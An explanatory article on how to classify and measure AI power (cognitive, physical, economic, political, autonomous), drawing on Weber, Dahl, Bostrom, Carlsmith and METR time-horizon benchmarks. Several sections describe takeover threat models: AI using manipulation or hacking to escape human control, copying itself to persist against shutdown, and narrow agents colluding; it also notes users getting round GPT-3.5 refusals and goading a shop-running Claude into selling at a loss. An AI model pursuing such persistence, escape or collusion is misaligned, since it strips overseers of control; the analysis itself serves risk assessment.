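# Dimensions of AI power: cognitive, physical, economic, political and autonomous influence

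## What it means for an AI system to have power

The power of an AI system is its ability to bring about outcomes, including ones that somebody resists. Two systems built on the same technology can differ greatly in power. A mediocre model connected to a company's payment system can have more power than a brilliant one kept on a machine with no network connection. One way to describe these differences is to divide power into five dimensions: cognitive capability, physical action, economic leverage, political and social influence, and autonomy. The ideas behind these dimensions are older than computing and come mostly from sociology and political science.

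### Weber and Dahl

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the chance that an actor in a social relationship can carry out their will even if others resist. That chance can rest on anything, including money, physical strength, charm or rank. Weber thought this definition too broad for much sociological work, so he also defined a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* (authority, or "imperative control"), as the chance that a particular group will obey a particular command. A big bank that forces other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if its managers can give those banks orders and expect them to obey.

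In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave a definition of power that is measurable, at least in principle. How much power one person, A, has over another, B, depends on how far A can make B act differently from how B would have acted without A. By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have kept right anyway.

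Dahl put a number on this. Take the probability that B responds in a given way if A does something (p₁), and subtract the probability that B responds that way if A does not (p₂). The difference is the amount of A's power over B in that matter:

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so M is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to about 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a father's request to mow the lawn always sends his son off swimming, the father affects the boy's behaviour but makes him less likely to mow the lawn. M does not depend on what A intended, which makes it easier to apply when A is a machine.

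The same subtraction works for a system that can only talk. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that acts on the world solely by advising a person, and restates Dahl in those terms. The baseline is how things would go without the advice, and the extent of the AI's power is a "compliance share", roughly how far the person follows the advice in place of that baseline. A chatbot that tells people to do what they were about to do anyway has no power over them in this sense, however many millions consult it. (Later theorists added control of the agenda and the shaping of people's wants to Dahl's picture.)

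### Power to and power over, held and exercised

Weber and Dahl both describe power *over* people, while another tradition starts from power *to* do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces this tradition to Thomas Hobbes, for whom power was a person's present means of getting some future good, and cites Hanna Pitkin's observation that the word is related to the Latin for "to be able". An AI system that can design a working enzyme has power to do something, and if it persuades a laboratory's staff to make the enzyme, it also has power over them.

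Philosophers disagree about how "power over" relates to "power to". Amy Allen and, in later work, Steven Lukes treat power over, the ability to impose one's will on others, as one kind of power to. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two are different concepts and should not be merged. The first view is probably more useful for AI, because a tester can then treat persuading a customer and proving a lemma alike, as things a system can or cannot do.

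*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power in terms of the options an agent has at a given position in a decision tree. Each plan open to the agent leads to a *lottery*, a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. On the simplest definition, position X gives strictly more power than position Y if X offers every lottery that Y offers and at least one that Y does not. This leaves many pairs of positions unranked, because neither gives more power if each offers a lottery the other lacks.

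Power in this sense is what an actor *could* do. Lukes came to call it "a potentiality, not an actuality", one that may never be realised. The policeman at the junction still has the power to divert traffic when the road is empty. People who assess an AI system before its release rely on this reading because they have to judge abilities that nobody has yet seen in use.

Power is different from the resources that supply it, such as money or computers. Dahl calls these resources the *base* of power and describes the base as "inert". The professor's base is the right to fail students. If Jones has already decided to leave the university, the professor still has that right and can make the same threat, but the chance that Jones opens the book stays at 1 in 100, so the professor no longer has power over Jones. A professor who never threatens anyone still has plenty of power if the threat would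 work.

The philosopher Peter Morriss called reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding replies that whether it is a fallacy depends on how one measures the resources. That seems right. For example, the money in an AI system's account is evidence of its power only if we also know who will sell to it and what they will sell.

### Capability, affordances, propensity and influence

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between what a system can do, what its surroundings let it do, what it tends to do, and what changes because of it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, makes most of these distinctions. It was written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

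*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a *capability* if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". The quotation marks leave open whether a model really tries anything. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. "Absolute" capabilities are what a system could do in at least some surroundings, and "contextual" capabilities are what it can do in its present ones. A model in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it lacks the contextual capability until somebody loads it onto a running machine. "Reachable" capabilities also include whatever the system could do after getting itself further access. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could browse to an online calculator. Reachable capabilities matter most for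 judging power, because a list of what a system has access to today will understate the power of a system that can extend that list.

*Affordances* are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a deployment gives a system, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to run code. Broadly defined, they include permissions, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats permissions separately. A system may be able to read posts on a social media site without being authorised to publish any, or be authorised to publish but unable to reach the site. The distinction matters for safeguards because a system that ignores its instructions can break a rule against posting, but it cannot post without a connection.

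A *propensity* is what a system tends to do with its abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful text, but users who got round the refusals showed that it could. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that more of a capability consistently improves performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. For example, an agent is useless if it refuses too readily and gets exploited if it agrees too readily.

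*Influence* is the difference the system actually makes, which is Dahl's M observed after the event. It depends on all of the above and on how people respond.

### The same model in a chat window and in a shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, and the model was in charge of inventory and prices. It was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison, in *Project Vend*, lists some of its other tools, including web search, a tool for keeping notes and a channel for talking to customers on Slack, the office messaging service.

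When a shopkeeper asks Claude Sonnet 3.7 in an ordinary chat window what to charge for a can of cola, the model has some power, but only through the shopkeeper, who may ignore the advice. Its M is how far the answer moves the price from what the shopkeeper would have charged anyway. In the office shop, the model can still give advice, but it also sets the price customers pay, and it can commit money and dispose of goods. By the lottery definition, it has strictly more power in the office shop, although its underlying capability is the same.

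The agent used that power badly. Anthropic later reported that the shop lost money over time and that mischievous employees had goaded the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In Dahl's sense, the customers had power over the agent. The account and the fridge increased both the agent's power and its exposure to manipulation, since a model in a chat window has no stock that anyone could talk it out of. For a second phase, the two companies upgraded the model and made other adjustments. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026.

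### Whose power is it?

Anthropic could have unplugged the fridge at any moment, so one might say that Anthropic held the power all along. Much writing on AI and power does concern power that people hold and exercise through AI. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow from Weber to describe how AI might let one actor or a small group disempower most of humanity. For example, a head of state might no longer need the cooperation of generals and officials because loyal AI systems do their work.

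*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary organisations. Weber distinguished the formal right to command from the likelihood that anybody obeys. The paper argues that the gap between the two persists with AI agents but moves to whoever designs and configures them, a role that often escapes scrutiny. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, treating AI as a centre of power in its own right, alongside the state, enterprises and the people.

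Both descriptions can be true of one system. A rough test is to vary the person's instruction while holding the system fixed, and then to vary the system's choices while holding the instruction fixed. If outcomes depend only on the instruction, as with a payroll script, the person holds the power and the system is a tool. If the instruction leaves many outcomes open and the system's outputs determine which of them happens, the system holds some power within that range. Staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs decided that there would be a shop and that it should make a profit, but the AI system running it decided to sell tungsten below cost. A human manager is in much the same position, and has power even though the owner can dismiss them.

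The harder objection is that a model, unlike a manager, may not want anything. Weber's definition of power refers to an actor's *will*. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* restricts social power to intentional agents and distinguishes it from "entity power", the causal power that any object has, such as acid's power to dissolve metal. On this view, a model without intentions has only entity power. In *Nobody to shoot*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) debate a related case, in which people are clearly constrained but no identifiable actor seems responsible. Clarissa Hayward would still call this power, but Lukes holds that the word requires an agent.

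That view is too strict for present purposes. Dahl's measure does not require intent, and he was willing to count roles and offices as actors. He limited himself to human beings largely because they gave him enough to study. More important, a system can behave in a goal-directed way without wanting anything in the human sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them into barriers, and the seekers learned to get past the barriers with ramps, although the agents earned points only for hiding or finding. A system that replans when someone blocks it differs from acid, which does not look for another way in when someone coats the metal. "Despite resistance" therefore has a clear meaning for such a system, even where "will" has none.

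An AI system can therefore be said to hold power when its outputs decide matters that no person has decided, especially when it keeps pursuing the same result despite obstacles. A definition that covers both people and machines would be that power is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes, including against resistance, whether or not the actor uses that ability. Describing a system as holding power does not shift blame onto it, and the people who gave an agent its account remain responsible for doing so.

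### The five dimensions

Cognitive capability is how well a system reasons, plans, learns and solves problems. Physical action is its ability to change the material world, through machines or through people who carry out its instructions. Economic leverage is its control over money, goods, labour or services that others depend on. Political and social influence is its ability to shape beliefs, agendas and binding decisions, by persuasion or because someone has given it the authority to decide. Autonomy is how far it acts without human direction, approval, correction or support.

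A safety assessor, who has to judge whether a system could cause unacceptable harm, has practical reasons to assess these dimensions separately. A model that proves theorems but owns nothing and a weak reasoner that directs a company's payments each have options the other lacks, so the lottery definition cannot rank them. A single score would rank them anyway and hide why each is a concern. The dimensions also need different remedies, since a spending cap limits what an agent can buy but not what it can persuade people to do. The assessor also cannot infer one dimension from another, because researchers dispute how far intelligence brings other kinds of power with it.

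Most of the dimensions depend on both capabilities and affordances, so they do not divide neatly between the two. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. It lists the ability to control physical systems as a capability and access to those systems as an affordance. Autonomy appears both as a capability to operate autonomously and as the level of human oversight. Money is on none of the lists, though the Code calls them non-exhaustive. Sharkey and colleagues argue that capability and affordances vary independently and that scrutiny should increase when either grows. For example, an assessor who tested only Claude's reasoning would have had little warning about its tungsten cube purchases.

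## Ways of dividing AI power into kinds

Writers have divided AI power in several other ways. Some list the skills a system might have or the things it might acquire. Others start with the sources of power in human societies, or with the properties that make a system an agent.

### Skills

The best-known list of skills is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists their uses. *Intelligence amplification* would let an AI make itself smarter. *Strategizing* would help it reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and *social manipulation* would help it win support or escape human control. With *hacking* it could steal money, hardware and infrastructure, and with *technology research* it could develop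 weapons, surveillance or space transport. *Economic productivity* would earn it money to pay for these activities.

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so testing an AI alone cannot show whether it has one. An AI that beats every human hacker in a contest does not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using AI of their own, can still keep it out. An AI that did have it could lose it if defenders improved, even if its own hacking got no worse.

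The six skills may not stay separate. An AI that is strong only at AI research might use that ability to build the social skills it lacks, so an assessor who finds no skill at manipulation today cannot assume the AI will still lack it next year.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to an assumption behind the whole chapter, that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection weakens the evolutionary evidence that intelligence is a strong source of power, without showing that it is a weak one.

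### Things a system could acquire

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws on Bostrom's superpowers but focuses more on what a system could acquire. He lists eleven factors that would affect whether a power-seeking AI system gains power. Capability enhancement, hacking, social influence and technology development are close to Bostrom's skills. Computing power, money, human labour and automated infrastructure (factories, power grids, vehicles) are resources a system might buy, steal or persuade people to provide. The remaining three are secrecy, coordination and destructive capacity.

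Carlsmith gives limits as well as uses, which makes his list more helpful than Bostrom's for judging real systems. For example, a chip factory costs billions of dollars, a laboratory needs workers and is hard to hide, and a skilled hacker still has to beat the defences in place at the time. Carlsmith cites Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers" to make the general point that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's capability.

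The items on this list are of different types. Money is a resource, hacking is a way to get resources, secrecy makes it easier to get them unopposed, and destruction is something a system might use them for. Some items also overlap. Carlsmith's routes to human labour are payment, promises, persuasion and coercion, so a system could obtain the same ten workers through economic leverage, social influence or threats. This matters little for Carlsmith's list, which was intended only as illustration, but an assessor who scored every item would count some power twice. An agent with $10,000 can spend it on hiring people or keep it, so scoring the agent for both the money and the labour would overstate what it can do.

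### Sources of power in human societies

The sociologist Michael Mann divided power according to the kinds of organisation that have produced it through history. Domhoff summarises Mann's four kinds of power in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Ideological power comes from organisations concerned with meaning, norms and ritual, such as the Catholic Church. Economic power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming the things people need. Military power is organised physical violence, and political power is the state's regulation of a territory.

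Most theorists treat military power as part of state power, but Mann uses historical evidence to separate the two. The first states had little or no military capability, and most later states did not control all the armed forces in the territory they claimed. Some armies made conquests without being controlled by any state. Even an army that officially answers to the state is usually a separate institution, which is why generals can overthrow governments. This evidence supports the separation because in each case an actor has one kind of power without the other.

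However, Mann described his four sources of power as overlapping networks, "not dimensions, levels, or factors of a single social totality". In his account the networks fuse and borrow from each other, and any kind of power can turn into any other, which leads Domhoff to compare power to energy in physics. This is a reason to doubt that five separate scores can describe AI power. The objection is probably weaker for a single AI system than for a society, since someone can list the accounts, permissions and machines a system has. It becomes stronger again once a company or a government depends on the system.

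*The Digital Gorilla* adapts Mann's scheme to AI and divides power into five "modalities". Economic power allocates or withholds resources, authoritative power is command that people accept as legitimate, and physical power is force or control over movement and space. The other two concern information. Epistemic power is control over data and over what counts as fact, while narrative power shapes how people interpret the facts. This distinction suits AI well because a search engine affects which documents a person finds, and a companion chatbot can affect what the person makes of them.

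According to the paper, AI's power today is most obvious in these two informational kinds, and epistemic power is "upstream" of the rest. Whoever controls information has an advantage in markets, can choose the evidence policymakers see, and can supply the data military targeting relies on. If so, epistemic power will be hard to measure apart from its effects on the other kinds.

According to the paper, an AI system has only the authority that people delegate to it. In 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to grade students who could not sit their exams because of COVID-19. After a public outcry, the government abandoned the algorithm and returned to teachers' assessments. The algorithm could still calculate grades as before, but it no longer had any authority.

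Neither Mann's scheme nor *The Digital Gorilla*'s has a category for reasoning ability or autonomy. This is presumably because the schemes were built around states, churches and firms, which consist of people who can reason and act on their own, while an AI system may be unable to do either.

### Properties of an agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the system itself, using four properties. *Autonomy* means much the same as it does in the five dimensions. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. *Goal complexity* is how complicated a goal the system can pursue, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle.

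Efficacy comes closest to power as Weber or Dahl understood it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it from 0 to 5, based on how much control a system has and in which environment. The environment can be simulated, "mediated" (people have to act on the system's output) or physical. A system that can only observe gets 0 in all three. A system with constrained abilities in the physical world gets 3, and so does a system with intermediate abilities that works through people.

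Financial actions do not fit this grid well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. An executed trade is not simulated, does not require a person to act, and moves no physical object, so it does not clearly belong to any of the three environments.

They also apply the four properties to real systems, which gives some evidence on whether the properties vary independently. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, both get level 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy and Claude gets 3. A Waymo self-driving car is two levels above the older chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 on both autonomy and efficacy but one level below it on generality. However, no system scores higher than another on efficacy but lower on goal complexity.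 Four systems graded by judgement are limited evidence, but they give no reason to think that efficacy and goal complexity vary independently.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use three "pillars of agency": affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Each is a matter of degree. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, although developers usually make it so with further training.

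Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probabilities of answers to questions and pursues no goals, and they also restrict its affordances for redundancy. Their scheme is meant for deciding what to take away from a dangerous system, and it works less well as a description of power. It puts a bank account, a robot arm and a million followers in the single category of "affordances". Goal-directedness is also closer to a propensity than to a kind of power, since wanting an outcome does not by itself make a system more able to bring it about.

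### The schemes side by side

The table places each scheme's categories under the five dimensions, though some placements are debatable. A dash means the scheme has no separate category for that dimension.

| Scheme | Cognitive capability | Physical action | Economic leverage | Political and social influence | Autonomy | Outside the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | Intelligence amplification, strategizing, technology research | – | Economic productivity | Social manipulation | – | Hacking |
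| Carlsmith | Capability enhancement, technology development | Automated infrastructure | Money, human labour, computing power | Social influence | Secrecy, in part | Hacking, number of copies, coordination, destructive capacity |
| Mann's four sources | – | Military, in part | Economic | Ideological, political | – | Organised violence |
| *The Digital Gorilla* | – | Physical | Economic | Epistemic, narrative, authoritative | – | Force and threats, control of data |
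| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity, generality | Efficacy in physical environments | – | Efficacy in mediated environments | Autonomy | – |
| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence | Affordances | Affordances | Affordances | – | Goal-directedness |

No other scheme has a separate category for each of the five dimensions. Schemes based on human societies omit reasoning and autonomy, and those based on agents barely cover money. This is some reason to prefer the five-part scheme, although the last column counts against it.

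Hacking is partly a cognitive skill, but a successful hacker could gain money, control of machinery or somebody else's authority. It also makes any list of a system's affordances unreliable, because a hacker gets access that nobody granted.

Military force is a worse omission. Under "physical action", an armed drone and a forklift truck might get similar scores for moving things around, but the drone can also change people's behavior while it sits on the ground, because they fear it. Political and social influence, as defined here, works through persuasion or delegated authority, so threats and blackmail don't clearly fit any category. The simplest fix is to record coercion separately whenever a system has weapons or damaging information.

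There is also persistence, a system's ability to keep running when somebody wants to stop it. A system might persist because it has copied itself to many computers, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues discuss, or because an organisation cannot cope without it. *The Digital Gorilla* calls the second case "infrastructural embeddedness" and gives the example of an automated hiring system around which a company has redesigned its procedures. Copying is a matter of autonomy, while dependence is closer to economic leverage. An assessor who scores these separately could therefore give middling scores on both to a system that nobody can remove.

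The number of copies is probably best treated as a multiplier for some kinds of power but not others. A thousand copies of a persuasive chatbot can talk to a thousand times as many people, but a thousand copies of a shopping agent that share one bank account have no more money to spend than one copy does. Carlsmith adds that copies may coordinate and share information much better than human groups do. If so, the group could do things that no single copy could, and testing one copy would not reveal them.

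### Three tests for a dimension

A dimension is useful to an assessor only if it adds information that the others do not. It should pass three tests:

1. **It varies independently.** Two systems can differ on it while matching on the rest.
2. **It has its own measure.** Somebody can measure it directly, without inferring it from the other dimensions.
3. **Somebody can limit it separately.** There is a way to reduce it that leaves the others roughly as they were.

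A theorem prover with no tools receives a problem and returns a proof. It may reason better than any mathematician, but it has no money, no machinery and hardly any influence beyond the people who read its proofs. Its reasoning can be measured by how many problems it solves and how difficult they are. The third test is harder, because nobody can easily remove reasoning ability from a finished model without damaging much else. Developers can restrict it earlier, however. Bengio and colleagues describe training a system on a limited dataset for one task, or distilling a narrow system from a general one. The resulting system could be superhuman in its domain and still lack skills it would need to escape control, such as persuasion and hacking.

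A welding robot in a car factory is nearly the reverse. It cannot reason, but it can reshape steel or break a person's arm. Engineers measure its reach, speed and force in physical units, and they limit it with a fence or an emergency stop, neither of which changes its software. In this case, physical action easily passes all three tests. It passes less clearly for a system that acts through people, because measuring how reliably workers carry out its instructions also means measuring its influence.

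The economic leverage of a trading program that can only place buy and sell orders depends on how much money it controls. Two copies, one with $1,000 and the other with $1 billion, have the same skill but very different effects on a market. Capping the size of the program's positions limits its leverage without reducing its skill.

The trading program also shows that kinds of power are not always independent. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader argued that a program limited to such orders could still acquire a very large share of the world's assets and disrupt the economy. Another replied that the world would shut down the stock markets, or make people sign for shares in person, rather than tolerate this. Both may be partly right. A program that held trillions of dollars would matter politically even if it could not write a sentence, but how long it kept the money would depend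 on whether governments and exchanges continued to honour its trades. Economic power, which is easy to distinguish from political power at $1,000, may therefore be impossible to distinguish from it at $10 trillion.

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos that people see, has influence but little other power. It doesn't need to hold a conversation or own anything. *The Digital Gorilla* notes that people who make content change their style to suit such systems, so the influence reaches producers as well as audiences. In principle, researchers could measure this influence with Dahl's subtraction, by showing one group the recommended feed and a similar group an unranked one, then comparing what they do next. Replacing the ranking with a chronological feed removes much of the influence without making the underlying model less capable.

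So cognitive capability, physical action, economic leverage and influence all pass, at least at ordinary levels. The first of two qualifications is that a limit on one system may not hold for a combination of systems. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow AI agents with complementary skills could collude. They also accept that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. An assessor therefore has to apply the third test to the whole arrangement, including other systems and the people who operate them.

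The second qualification is that capabilities other than these dimensions also pass the tests. Hacking passes because a brilliant mathematician can be a poor hacker, testers can measure it with hacking challenges, and better computer security limits what it can achieve without affecting anything else. Persuasion would pass as well. Cognitive capability is a set of skills that can vary separately, and treating it as one dimension is a choice to keep the list short. That choice is harmless for a chess program, but for a general model with internet access, an assessor should split up the skills and report hacking separately.

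### Is autonomy a kind of power?

Autonomy is the weakest of the five categories. The welding robot, the trading program and the recommender can all run for hours without a person approving each action. A wall clock also runs for years without direction or correction, so running unattended is very little evidence of how much a system can do.

There is still a good argument for calling autonomy power. Suppose two payment agents have the same skills and the same bank account, but one needs a manager's signature for every payment. The other can make every payment the manager would sign, and also those the manager would refuse. By the lottery definition, the second agent has strictly more power, and the two differ only in autonomy. An assessor can measure the difference by counting how often a person has to approve or step in, and the owner can remove it by requiring signatures again. Autonomy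 therefore satisfies the second and third tests.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention an old philosophical distinction between freedom from outside constraints and the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. An AI system's autonomy includes some of each. Freedom from constraint is largely a setting that an operator can change without changing the model. The capacity to manage without help depends heavily on how good the system is. An agent that often gets stuck is not very autonomous, even if nobody is supervising it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect advanced reasoning to increase autonomy, because it lets a system get round obstacles without human guidance. This second part of autonomy therefore overlaps considerably with cognitive capability, and counting it under both would exaggerate the power of a clever system.

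On balance, autonomy is better understood as a condition on using the other four kinds of power than as a fifth kind. It also affects who holds that power. When a manager reads and signs every payment, the power to pay is mostly the manager's, and it passes to the agent as the signatures become a formality. A description of a system should therefore cover autonomy separately, but it should not add autonomy to the other four, because more autonomy can't make up for having no money or no skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy similarly, saying that full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's efficacy is contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned.

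The exception is autonomy that a system can defend. A system that keeps operating after its owner has tried to stop it has brought about an outcome against resistance, which is power in Weber's sense even if the system never uses its autonomy for anything else.

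## Cognitive capability

Cognitive capability includes reasoning, planning, knowledge, learning, reliability and the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A system can be strong in some of these areas and weak in others. For example, a chatbot may have more medical knowledge than any one doctor but no memory of a patient from last week.

Researchers usually measure cognitive abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Benchmark scores rank models fairly well, but it is hard to tell what a score means in practice. If a model goes from 60% to 70% on a mathematics benchmark, nobody can tell from that alone what new jobs it could do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to address this by measuring tasks by how long they take humans.

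### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
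2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

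The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* the horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls off, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any value of b. A hypothetical model with a 60-minute horizon and b = 1 has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports for real models, is therefore only 15 minutes.

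METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the shop in Anthropic's office, a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes, which was about the best any model could do in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

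Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 27 hours. Nor does it mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 27-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be one that nobody could easily split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

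### Problems with the time horizon

The human completion times are the weakest part of the method. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, a few results could also change a strong model's estimated horizon substantially. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

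The direction of the errors is also unclear. METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the newest figure had an error that size, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

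The trend is more reliable. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, but it could be wrong too if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were largely the same. It is reasonable to believe that horizons have grown very fast, but unclear whether they double every three months or every five.

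Equal multiples of human time also may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon, at under 4 minutes, was within this 2-to-30-minute range, and the leading models since early 2025 have been beyond it. So the chart probably overstates the progress made up to 2024 more than the progress made since.

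Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has constant units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Every scale measures something related to capability, but a small step on it could be a large step in what a system can do, or the reverse. This is mostly not a problem for rankings, but it makes claims about speed harder to defend, and "the horizon has doubled" is safer than "the model is twice as capable".

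METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. They also suit someone new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced employee could do.

### One ability or many?

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI examined how few underlying factors could reproduce many AI models' scores on many benchmarks. One factor stood out, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A weaker second factor distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

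This resembles the "general intelligence" factor in human test scores, but a benchmark of easy questions gives reason to doubt that one number is enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. Each model answered every prompt six times, so the results show both how often a model is right and how often it is right every time.

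A model's single-try score can be much higher than its chance of answering correctly every time. If a model gets a question right in five of six tries, its single-try score is 83%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers avoid the mistake, so its chance of getting four out of four right is one in three. The strictest score in the exam requires four correct answers out of four on all four versions of a question. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try and 29.4 points behind it on the strict score.

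The common factor is also visible in these results. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four question categories, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last in three of them. But scores within a single model differ greatly between categories. Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 81.5% on reasoning and language and 30.5% on vision. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. Reducing the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 points on vision, so the two abilities do not depend equally on reasoning effort.

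The models' weaknesses are also unlike people's. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was one of the models' weakest areas. So an employer can't assume that a model good at logic can also count objects, as they safely could with a person.

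Models' scores can share a strong common factor even when each model is much better at some tasks than others. For example, if three models score 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics and 10, 30 and 50 on vision, their mathematics scores predict their vision scores perfectly. A single factor then explains all the differences between the models, but each model still scores 30 points lower on vision. Because the common factor describes how models differ from each other, it is useful for ranking them and tracking progress, but someone assessing a single system needs to know where that system's gaps are.

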